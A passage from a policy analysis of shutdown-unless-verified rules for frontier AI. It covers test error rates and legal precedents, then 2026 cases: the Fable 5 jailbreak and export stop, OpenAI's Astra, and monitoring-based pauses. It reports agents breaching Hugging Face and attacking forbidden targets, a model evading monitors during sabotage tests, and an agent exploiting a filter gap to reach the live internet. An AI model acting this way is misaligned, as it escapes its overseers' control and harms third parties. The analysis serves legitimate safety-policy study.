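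Internal tests need much more access than behavioural ones. A verifier needs the weights or activations and a suitable set of examples, which independent verifiers seldom get. Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which a verifier would work inside secure hardware that keeps the weights sealed. The verifier would try to reproduce the results of a probe, an experiment that changes the activations, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. It would publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller experiments are practical now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but the full set of tests is not yet practical above about 400 billion. They also concede that developers might train a model so that the probe gives the desired result.

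### Which legal claims can testers verify?

| Claim in a law or safety case | Verifiable? | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the required tests and reported them | Now | Records, and reruns of a sample |
| The model can perform a named dangerous task | Now | One well-documented success |
| Error or bias is below a stated rate on a defined task | Now | A large enough representative sample |
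| The model gives no material help with making a weapon | In part | A limit on the help measured for particular tasks and users |
| The safeguards are adequate | In part | Resistance to the attacks tried, with a stated level of skill and effort |
| An agent cannot act outside set limits | In part | Tests of the controls around it, if they cover every connection |
| Serious failures in general use are rarer than one in a million | In part | A forecast that holds while use stays similar |
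| Nobody can get round the safeguards | Not yet | No successful attack so far |
| The model has no hidden objective and will not deceive its overseers | Not yet | No sign of either under known methods |

The wording of the law matters most for the middle group of claims. "The safeguards are adequate" becomes testable if the law specifies who attacks them, for how long, and how much harmful help counts as a failure. Passing such a test assures the public of less than the original wording suggests, so the law should state that limit openly. A "stop unless verified" rule that required proof of either of the last two claims would stop every model it covered, unless the regulator quietly accepted weaker proof.

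## How often would a shutdown default fire, and when is it worth the cost?

The number of models a shutdown default would stop depends on how many get a clear pass before the deadline. Nobody knows how many frontier models would, and developers publish too little for outsiders to estimate it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine public disclosures from frontier developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials.

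In a hypothetical example, a rule covers 100 models, 5 of which are dangerous. At the deadline, 95% of the dangerous models and 60% of the safe ones are unverified because they failed the check, got an inconclusive result or missed it.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified, so stopped | 4.75 | 57 | 61.75 |
| Passed, so still running | 0.25 | 38 | 38.25 |
| All models | 5 | 95 | 100 |

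On average, the default fires for about 62 of every 100 models, and 57 of those are false stops. The chance that an unverified model is dangerous is 4.75 in 61.75, or 7.7%, compared with 5% before testing. For a model that passed, the chance is about 0.7%. Passing is therefore stronger evidence of safety than not passing is of danger.

### When stopping a model pays

A rule that is wrong in 92% of the cases where it fires can still be justified, depending on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *L* be the harm averted by stopping a dangerous model, and *C* the loss from stopping any model, including revenue and benefits to users. If the chance of danger is *p*, stopping averts *pL* on average, so it is worthwhile when *L*/*C* is greater than 1/*p*. That threshold is 13 for an unverified model, 20 for an untested one and 153 for one that passed. Kaur derives almost the same rule but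 counts *C* only when the delay was unnecessary, which would lower the threshold for an unverified model from 13 to 12.

To compare whole policies, we also assume that 2 of the 5 dangerous models clearly fail their tests and that none of the safe ones do. The table gives each policy's total expected loss for the 100 models, counting both the stops and the harm from dangerous models left running. One unit is the loss from one stop.

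| *L*/*C* | Stop none | Stop if found dangerous | Stop unless verified | Stop all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 32 | 64 | 100 |
| 50 | 250 | 152 | 74 | 100 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 602 | 112 | 100 |

At a ratio of 50, "stop unless verified" leads to the smallest loss, even though it makes 57 false stops. At a ratio of 10, it leads to twice the loss of stopping only when a model is found dangerous. At a ratio of 200, even the models that passed are too risky to run, so testing doesn't affect the decision.

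The threshold of 13 is too low for choosing the strict rule, though, because the two wordings differ only in how they treat inconclusive and missed cases. The example has 59.75 of those, of which 2.75, or 4.6%, are dangerous. That is slightly below the original 5% because the clear failures have already taken out some of the dangerous models. Stopping these cases as well is worthwhile only when *L*/*C* is above about 22.

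Some inconclusive results are more worrying than others. According to a company statement that Perez quotes, the doubt about OpenAI's Astra arose because its preliminary results were so strong. A model whose result is inconclusive because it did alarmingly well is more likely to be dangerous than one whose test had too few volunteers, and a default that treats the two alike ignores that difference.

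A harm of $1 billion, the property-damage threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would justify stopping an unverified model only if the stop cost less than about $77 million. A developer that earns $10 billion a year from a model would lose that much revenue in three days. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the same calculation would justify a stop costing up to $77 billion, or nearly eight years of that revenue. Revenue is a crude measure of the cost to society, since some customers will switch to another model and others will lose more than they paid.

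*L* includes only harm that the stop would prevent. If users move to a similar model, or copies keep running elsewhere, a stop might prevent a tenth of the total harm. The total harm would then have to exceed 130 times the cost, rather than 13.

The assumption that 5% of models are dangerous matters even more. The threshold for stopping an unverified model rises from 13 to 64 if 1% are dangerous, and falls to 3.5 if 20% are. Two people who agree about the quality of the tests could still disagree about the rule because they estimate this percentage differently. No test described so far measures it directly.

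### What better tests would buy

Better tests would let more safe models pass. The next table varies only the share of safe models that end up unverified, and keeps the share for dangerous models at 95%.

| Safe models unverified | Models stopped | Of which safe | Chance that a stopped model is dangerous | Stopping pays when *L*/*C* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 86 | 5% | 19 |
| 60% | 62 | 57 | 8% | 13 |
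| 30% | 33 | 29 | 14% | 7 |
| 10% | 14 | 10 | 33% | 3 |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 60% to 10% would spare about 47 safe models per 100 tested without letting any more dangerous ones through. It would also make the remaining shutdowns much easier to defend.

A hypothetical test suggests that 60% may not be too pessimistic. Suppose dangerous models give a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000, safe ones to 1 in 2,000, and a single harmful answer prevents a pass. By the 3/*n* rule, about 3,000 independent prompts would limit a dangerous model's chance of passing to 5%, but a safe model would also give at least one harmful answer in 78% of such tests. To get both error rates down to 5%, the assessor would need roughly 33,000 prompts and a pass mark of 23 harmful answers or fewer, which officials would probably find hard to defend to a legislature.

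Suppose a regulator thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially considers the model equally likely to be dangerous or safe. By Kaur's calculation, the regulator would need 915 prompts without a failure if a dangerous model fails once in 100 prompts, and about 92,000 if it fails once in 10,000. Starting from the example's 5% chance of danger instead cuts both numbers by nearly two thirds, but the second is still about 100 times the first. When failures are rare, the default may therefore fire mainly because nobody could collect enough data.

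A test that better separates dangerous models from safe ones can be more useful than a larger test. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign failed to break a model, that would provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts in a benchmark where dangerous models fail once in 1,000. Applied to the 100 models, the campaign would stop only 14, of which about 10 would be safe. If it also broke 85% of safe models, it would stop 85, and failing to break a model would be little evidence of safety, even though the campaign would still break 90% of dangerous models.

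Those rates are illustrations, and the real ones would have to be measured. To measure the 90%, testers would run the campaign against reference models known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the success rates of their attacks against them. The 10% is harder to measure because it requires models that everyone accepts as safe.

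A high rate of inconclusive first results is tolerable if the follow-up is quick. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) tested a cautious rule on toxicity data. The rule settled only 0.66% of cases immediately and sent the rest for a further measurement, after which 0.027% of decisions were wrong. The extra measurements were worthwhile only if each cost less than about 1.2% of the cost of a wrong decision. In a set of materials data, the limit was about 21%. These are chemical and physical measurements, and a comparable follow-up for a frontier model could take months, with the model out of service.

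### How false stops add up

A rule for frontier models would probably require several tests, covering areas such as biology, cyberattacks and loss of control. If a safe model has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of twelve independent tests, it has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of passing all twelve. The default would therefore shut down 46% of such models.

Repeating tests over time has the same effect. Running one such test each quarter would stop 19% of safe models at least once within a year, and running all twelve each quarter would stop 91%. Real tests overlap, so the actual figures would be lower, but a regulator who looks at each test separately could easily miss the problem. The example's 60% doesn't require terrible tests either, since a safe model with a 93% chance of passing each of twelve tests on time would end up unverified 58% of the time.

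The assessor could keep the total false-alarm rate at 5% by lowering the rate on each of the twelve tests to about 0.4%. With the same amount of data, this would let more of the dangerous models pass. The assessor could instead repeat any test that raises an alarm and stop the model only if the repeat raises one too. If the repeats were independent, false stops would fall from 46% to 3%, but a test that catches 90% of dangerous models in one run would catch 81% when two alarms are required.

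Letting developers choose the retests would be much worse. In the main example, a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing each test, so it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. A law would need to count every attempt, including those the developer abandoned halfway.

### Too few assessors

So far the example has assumed that assessors check every model. If they have time for only 70 of the 100, and choose them without regard to danger, the default would stop the other 30 and the same share of the 70 as before. The number of models stopped would rise from 62 to 73, of which 68 would be safe. A check missed for lack of time is no evidence of danger or safety, so each of the 30 still has a 5% chance of being dangerous.

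This could easily happen in the United States. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts 2026 funding for CAISI, the US testing center, at about $15 million, and reports that its British counterpart has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. One bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, and a draft of another would authorize $100 million. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the division as tiny and without a permanent leader.

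Under a shutdown default, staffing decisions in Washington would determine which models may run. White House advisers including David Sacks have warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. An administration that shares this worry could hire more assessors, but it could also make the tests easier.

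### The case for a strict default

Advocates of a strict default argue that a developer can restart a paused model, but nobody can undo a pandemic. A temporary stop can be reversed, so it has a smaller *C* in the formula. If *C* is 100 units for losing a model permanently and 5 for a three-month delay, the harm needed to justify stopping an unverified model falls from 1,300 units to 65 when the stop is temporary. This holds only if the model has a way to return to service; otherwise *C* rises back toward 100.

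Opponents answer that the harm from delay can be irreversible too. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) objects that the innovation lost to precaution goes unseen, and borrows the astronomer Martin Rees's phrase "the hidden cost of saying no". For example, a patient who dies while a useful medical model is out of service can't benefit when it returns. After the action against Fable 5, the economist Tyler Cowen, who sits on an Anthropic advisory board, made the broader complaint in The Free Press that such moves could cripple AI progress. These losses belong in *C*, and advocates often leave them out. But they rule out a strict default only if they are large compared with the expected harm, and Technology Liberation Front's general argument cannot establish that for any particular model.

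Another argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it has more information. It has the weights and the training data, knows about tests it ran and never published, and can usually produce new evidence more cheaply than an agency can. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, therefore wants policy to presume harm and require a technology's owner or operator to prove that specific harms are absent or under control.

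American chemical regulation shows what can happen when the government carries the burden of proof. About 62,000 chemicals were in commerce when the Environmental Protection Agency began reviewing them in 1979. By 2006 the agency had used its powers to require tests on fewer than 200, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2006), testimony from Congress's audit office, the GAO. The GAO blamed the cost and time of obtaining data. A voluntary program collected data on about 2,800.

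### Rules that make people reveal what they know

The most interesting argument for a strict default is that it might not fire often, because developers would work to avoid it. The law professors Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described this mechanism in 1989. They called it a penalty default, a rule set at terms the parties don't want so that those who know more have a reason to reveal what they know.

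Their main example was *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering a crankshaft, and the miller sued for the lost profits. The court held that the carrier didn't owe them unless it had known about the special circumstances. A miller who wants protection therefore has to tell the carrier in advance how much depends on the delivery, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

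*Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) applied the idea to public regulation, and *A Penalty Default Approach to Preemptive Harm Disclosure and Mitigation* (Yew and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proposed it for AI systems. With a shutdown default, the unwelcome term is losing the model. Developers with good evidence of safety would hand it over, and those without it would try to produce some. Failing to provide evidence would then be more suspicious. If the pressure cut the share of safe models that end up unverified from 60% to 10%, a stopped model would have a one in three chance of being dangerous, as in the last row of the earlier table on better tests.

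California's Proposition 65, passed in 1986, is Karkkainen's strongest example. It requires businesses to warn anyone they expose to listed toxic chemicals unless they can show that the exposure poses no significant risk, which for carcinogens means no more than one extra cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. Businesses couldn't be sure that a warning was adequate or that their own risk assessments would hold up in court. But a state agency could set a numerical limit for a chemical, and any business below the limit was protected from lawsuits. This gave industry a reason to want limits, and it supplied data to help set them. California adopted nearly 300, much faster than under conventional regulation. Emissions of listed carcinogens into the air fell by 85% between 1988 and 1997, compared with 50% nationally, though other regulations probably account for some of the difference.

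A penalty default can also push a slow government to act. In 1984 Congress banned certain hazardous wastes from landfills after fixed dates unless they had been treated to EPA standards, which did not yet exist. The EPA had done very little about such standards for a decade, but after the law passed it met every deadline. The waste industry, which faced the ban, pressed the agency to write workable rules. Developers facing a shutdown default might similarly lobby hardest for a well-funded CAISI. That would address the shortage of assessors, provided that Congress responds before the deadline.

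In both cases the regulated companies could escape the default, either by reducing emissions below a set number or by treating their waste. The early history of the Endangered Species Act is less encouraging. From 1982 landowners could get a permit to disturb protected habitat if they produced an acceptable conservation plan. For years hardly any tried, because plans were expensive, approval was uncertain, and officials seldom enforced the prohibition. Plans became common only in the 1990s, after Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt made both the threat of enforcement and the offer of a permit more credible. By September 2001 there were more than 360 plans, covering 30 million acres.

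The same test applies to AI. A trial large enough to show that a model gives no material help with a weapon is expensive, but a developer that stands to lose billions can pay for it, so the threat of shutdown should produce evidence. No developer can currently prove, at any price, that a model has no hidden objective. A default that required this proof would stop all 100 models in the example, including the 95 safe ones, and would be worth its cost only if *L*/*C* were above 20.

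At that point the rule is a ban. Some people want one, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act explicitly proposes it. Supporters of a strict default could also argue that the threat of a ban would lead companies to invest heavily in new verification methods. It might, but the waste rules are a weak precedent for this, because Congress blamed the EPA's delay on neglect, and pressure is more reliable at correcting neglect than at making up for a lack of knowledge.

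The threat also has to be believable. Under the Clean Air Act, the federal government must impose its own pollution plan on a state that fails to produce an acceptable one. Most states have produced plans, but Karkkainen reports that, according to critics, the EPA lacks the staff to carry out the threat on a large scale and states exploit this with overly optimistic forecasts. If hospitals and banks depend on a model, its developer may likewise expect that no government would turn it off.

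### How developers and officials would respond

Developers could try to avoid the rule. They might train a model just below the computing threshold, release it in another country, or keep it for internal use if the law covers only public release. Broader coverage would prevent some of this, but it would also send more models to the same assessors and cause more missed checks.

A developer subject to the rule might prefer a missed check to a failed one. The model stops either way, but after a missed check the developer can blame the assessor and ask for more time, and there is no damaging test result for a court to see. Drafters could make extensions depend on who caused the delay. A developer that withheld access would get no extension, while one whose assessor was late might get a short extension with limits on the model's use.

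Voluntary testing is harder to protect, because a developer that tests for dangers beyond the required list may find one that forces its model to shut down, while a competitor that tests less keeps running. The law could require developers to report all serious findings and let a model return quickly after a repair, but neither measure would fully remove the advantage of not looking.

Many developers would narrow the safety claim, which can be a good thing. US federal agencies do something similar under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires a long environmental study for any project with significant effects. Agencies often avoid the study by redesigning a project or adding protective measures until they can declare the remaining effects insignificant. Karkkainen thinks this arguably helps the environment, even though agencies skip the study Congress wanted. A developer that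 can't verify that a model is safe for the general public could restrict who uses it or remove its access to laboratory equipment.

In the environmental version, agencies don't always have to carry out the measures they promised, and often nobody checks whether the measures worked. An AI developer could similarly make a narrow claim to pass verification and then quietly widen the model's use. To prevent this, the permission to run would have to cover only the uses in the claim, and any wider use would require a new check.

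Developers would most often ask for waivers. In the example, 62 developers would lose their models at the deadline, and 57 of them would truthfully say that their models were safe. The official could not tell them apart from the other 5. If the official granted half of the requests at random, about 2.6 of the 5 dangerous models would be running, compared with 0.25 under the rule as written. Officials would more likely favor the most widely used models, because stopping those costs most. But wide use can increase the potential harm in the same proportion as the cost of a stop. In that case *L*/*C* is unchanged, and popularity is no reason for a waiver.

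The power to grant waivers also gives officials something to bargain with. When Babbitt used the threat of the Endangered Species Act to get regional conservation plans in southern California, some landowners thought the negotiations looked like extortion, and Karkkainen concedes that the two are hard to tell apart. A government that could turn off an AI company's main product might demand favorable contract terms or political loyalty in return for an extension. Clear criteria make such demands harder. The Clean Air Act sets numerical targets that a state's plan must meet to avoid federal control, whereas the permits for disturbing habitat left far more to the official's discretion. A shutdown default attached to a vague standard such as "adequate safeguards" would leave developers similarly exposed to officials' discretion.

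## What happened when AI models were stopped or held back?

No government has yet stopped a frontier model for lack of safety verification. The closest cases date from 2025 and 2026. In one, the US government used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. In another, OpenAI delayed a release at the government's request. In the rest, Anthropic or OpenAI applied its own safety policy, so the developer also judged the evidence and decided when to resume.

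### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was the version for the public. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Agencies within the Commerce Department tested the model and approved it for launch, people close to the matter told the Financial Times, whose report The Irish Times ran as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

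Anthropic released both versions on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

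The stop itself took one day, Friday 12 June (times are Eastern):

- Early in the day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model.
- At 1 p.m., by the account of a source at Anthropic, the government phoned and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. It cited a national security threat and gave no details.
- At 5:21 p.m. the written directive arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed the government's approval before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model.
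- By about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone.

The reported 90-minute limit therefore came from a phone call and expired almost three hours before the order was issued. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the directive also covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out all of them. Its other models stayed available.

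Anthropic had senior technical staff in Washington by Sunday, but the talks ended on Tuesday without agreement. Officials gave different accounts of what would end the stop. According to press reports, they insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. But one official told the Financial Times that a patch for this jailbreak might be enough.

A new classifier from Anthropic was enough to get the controls lifted. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" it, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable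 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* reports. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

### Did the finding justify the order?

The government complained about Anthropic's attitude as well as the jailbreak. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak as no serious risk and refused to fix it (Semafor, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours" (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest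 AI models*).

The government may have had another reason for the order. Officials suspected that an organisation with ties to China had gained access to Mythos, and Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that access was the main worry, the jailbreak only triggered the order, and a classifier on Fable 5 would have done little to address the worry. But the government lifted the controls soon after Anthropic built one, so either the jailbreak did matter or other issues were settled privately in the talks.

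Anthropic's best evidence is a comparison with other models. It found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own small, cheap models, could write the same exploit. If that is right, stopping Fable 5 averted almost no harm, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but anyone who has the Amazon report could check it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and has read the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions defenders would ordinarily ask.

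Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, goes further and denies that there was a jailbreak, since the supposed attack was the instruction "fix this code". But he thinks that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down, that the White House needs the power to demand this, and that it deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency.

His position is more consistent than it may look. On that Friday, the officials had a report from a major cloud provider and no time to run comparisons, and the model's maker had called its underlying abilities too dangerous for the public. It would have been reasonable to take the model offline for a few days to run them. A 19-day stop is much harder to defend. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which suggests that the long stop achieved little.

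Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that the order took the best tools from defenders while Chinese models with downloadable weights were only months behind. Helen Toner, who heads a security research center at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, called export control "very poorly suited" to the aim because it shut out allied governments just when they were supposed to use the model for cyber defence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was "on very shaky legal ground". It relied on powers Congress never designed for software that people use over the internet, and courts have treated published code as protected speech.

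Other critics agreed with the aim but objected to the timing. Japan Today reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote that a functioning administration would have asked for more testing or safeguards before the release. According to the Financial Times, the government used its opportunity to do so and approved the launch.

### How a narrow finding became a total stop

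The Amazon report concerned one kind of request to one model, but the directive covered all uses of two models, and the nationality problem then extended it to every user. As a result, people who used Fable 5 for translation or tax advice lost access because of a doubt about code analysis.

The jailbreak is an especially weak explanation for including Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately removed some of Mythos 5's safeguards and restricted the model to approved organisations, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards revealed very little about Mythos 5. The suspicion about Chinese access would better explain its inclusion.

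The shutdown also caused problems for people outside the United States. Al Carns, a British MP and former minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. The hospitals had no time to move to a backup.

Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". This is true of a standard that forbids every jailbreak, but the government didn't hold to that standard in the end. It accepted a fix for a single technique, and the fix doesn't always work.

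Since then, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have been drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June finding would score low on the first two. But if the prompt was as simple as "fix this code", it would score high on the other two. A scale like this would have helped the two sides describe what they disagreed about. But to use it to decide whether to stop the model, Lutnick would also have needed a rule for combining the scores.

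The case is a poor guide to how a verification law would work. No statute set a standard or a deadline. Officials acted because they believed they had found a danger, though that finding was disputed. The case is therefore an example of "stop if found dangerous", and we can't use it to estimate how often missing or inconclusive evidence would trigger a default shutdown. The parties were also unusual, because the Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the company was fighting that in court. The administration said the order was unrelated to that dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly linked the two.

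The Financial Times reported that Fable 5 had passed the government's own tests days before its release, but passing protected it for only three days. A developer that can lose a model so soon after approval has less reason to spend months earning that approval, although a new finding can always justify re-examining a model that has passed.

### The GPT-5.6 delay

While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though under protest. The delay was in the news on 26 June and the general release followed on 9 July, according to reports Perez cites. Officials issued no order, but had leverage from voluntary testing agreements dating back to 2024.

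No published test result explains the delay, so we don't know whether GPT-5.6 failed a check, got an inconclusive result or was held up because testers were running late. A statute would at least have required the government to choose one of these reasons.

The delay also applied only to the public release. Some of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running GPT-5.6 Sol in an internal test. Hugging Face's defences stopped them without help from any regulator, developer or shutdown rule.

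OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards for the test. It later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, the model was checked in its safer setting during the two-week delay, and a rule that covers only public release would also miss the risk from tests run with reduced safeguards.

### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

Anthropic and OpenAI both sort models into levels by the harm the models could do, and each level requires stronger safeguards than the one below. Their policies therefore need a rule for cases where tests can't determine a model's level.

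Anthropic's policy reserved a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model, but in May 2025 it could not do so for Claude Opus 4. It didn't claim that the model had this ability, but released it on 22 May with the stronger protections, including classifiers for a narrow range of weapons questions and tighter security around the weights. The company said it might relax them if more testing showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

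The inconclusive result caused no publicly known delay. It did mean that Anthropic had to satisfy itself that its safeguards would hold even if the model had a dangerous ability, rather than prove that the model lacked it.

The same policy was originally closer to a shutdown default. The 2023 version required Anthropic to pause the training of more powerful models if their abilities exceeded the company's capacity to protect them. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the company "dialed back that language" in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps a promise to delay mainly for cases where Anthropic believes that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

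Anthropic gave two relevant reasons. First, a careful developer that stops alone may only let less careful competitors take the lead. Second, tests had often failed to establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which makes a pause that depends on the threshold hard to apply.

Both reasons are serious, and the first is also the standard argument for a legal rule, which would bind competitors too. But the revision shows how weak a voluntary commitment is as a default. Anthropic had never announced a pause under the old wording, and it removed the obligation as its models were becoming harder to clear with the tests.

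OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. The company treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, without definitive evidence that either had reached that threshold. It released both with extra safeguards.

### Astra and the Critical level

Astra was a bigger step, because no earlier OpenAI model had reached Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI decided on the night of 6 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

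The April 2025 version of the framework directed OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls suited to that level. This could have meant a complete halt, but OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the result as a slowdown.

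Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still paused while engineers moved them to more secure systems, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The engineers moved safety research first, which makes sense because the company needed it to answer the open question.

Astra had a perfect score on an existing test of exploit writing, but it might have seen material from that test in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on them, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then watched it break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. By 1 September, these results had led OpenAI to class the model as Critical in *Path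 to Astra* (2026). The same document declared its safeguards good enough for release, and OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

It took 25 days to get from an inconclusive result to a clear one, which indicated danger. The clear result made almost no difference to what happened next, because OpenAI had treated Astra as possibly Critical from the start. By September, the release depended on whether the safeguards were adequate, and OpenAI made that judgment itself.

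The evidence on Astra's safety was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving classifiers and other layers of defence to catch the rest. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI relied on monitoring as one of three safeguards, along with alignment training and security controls, and its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

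OpenAI also released the model in stages, and only a small group of testers had access to its most advanced cyber abilities at first.

### A shutdown default on a 30-minute clock

The rule closest to "stop unless verified" in these company documents applies to single runs of a model. OpenAI's monitoring system, which it expanded in August, checks for signs that a model is stealing data, gaining access it shouldn't have or disabling its safeguards. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

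This default has two advantages over a law on whole models. Staff can usually tell from logs whether an agent connected to a server it should not have, which is a much narrower question than whether a model is safe. A false stop also wastes only some hours of computing and can be undone the same day. However, the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the runs being monitored. The rule also depends on staff following it, even in the middle of the night, because they rather than software make the final decision to pause.

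### Stops after something went wrong

Developers stopped more work after a definite failure than after an inconclusive test. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused frontier models on its research computers for any run that could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly and then reviewed each job separately.

For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It wanted evidence from smaller runs that the models were behaving as intended and that the new safeguards worked. OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased, unnamed model that had played a key part in the breach, as Fortune (2026) reports.

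On 20 September another agent reached the live internet while practising web searches on a stored copy of the web. It was supposed to have no live connection. When the search tool returned useless results, the agent tried other ways of finding the answer, came across a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and all use of those models with tools.

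OpenAI's explanation shows how a safety case can fail. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet", the company wrote, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. Once the first assumption proved false, the argument that the training was safe no longer held, whatever the agent had done with its connection.

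Unlike most of the US bills, this pause had a stated restart condition. OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then do more red-teaming. It resumed training on 1 October, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. OpenAI never resumed training the model that had escaped, even though the reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour.

Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the red-teaming found problems beyond the original gap. OpenAI's testing agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that had kept limited internet access for purposes such as logging and authentication. On 23 October, three weeks after training resumed, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

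Meeting the restart condition had therefore not made the system secure. OpenAI's more useful response was to train its most capable models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate. It is much easier to check that a model has no internet connection than to check that a filter has no gaps.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

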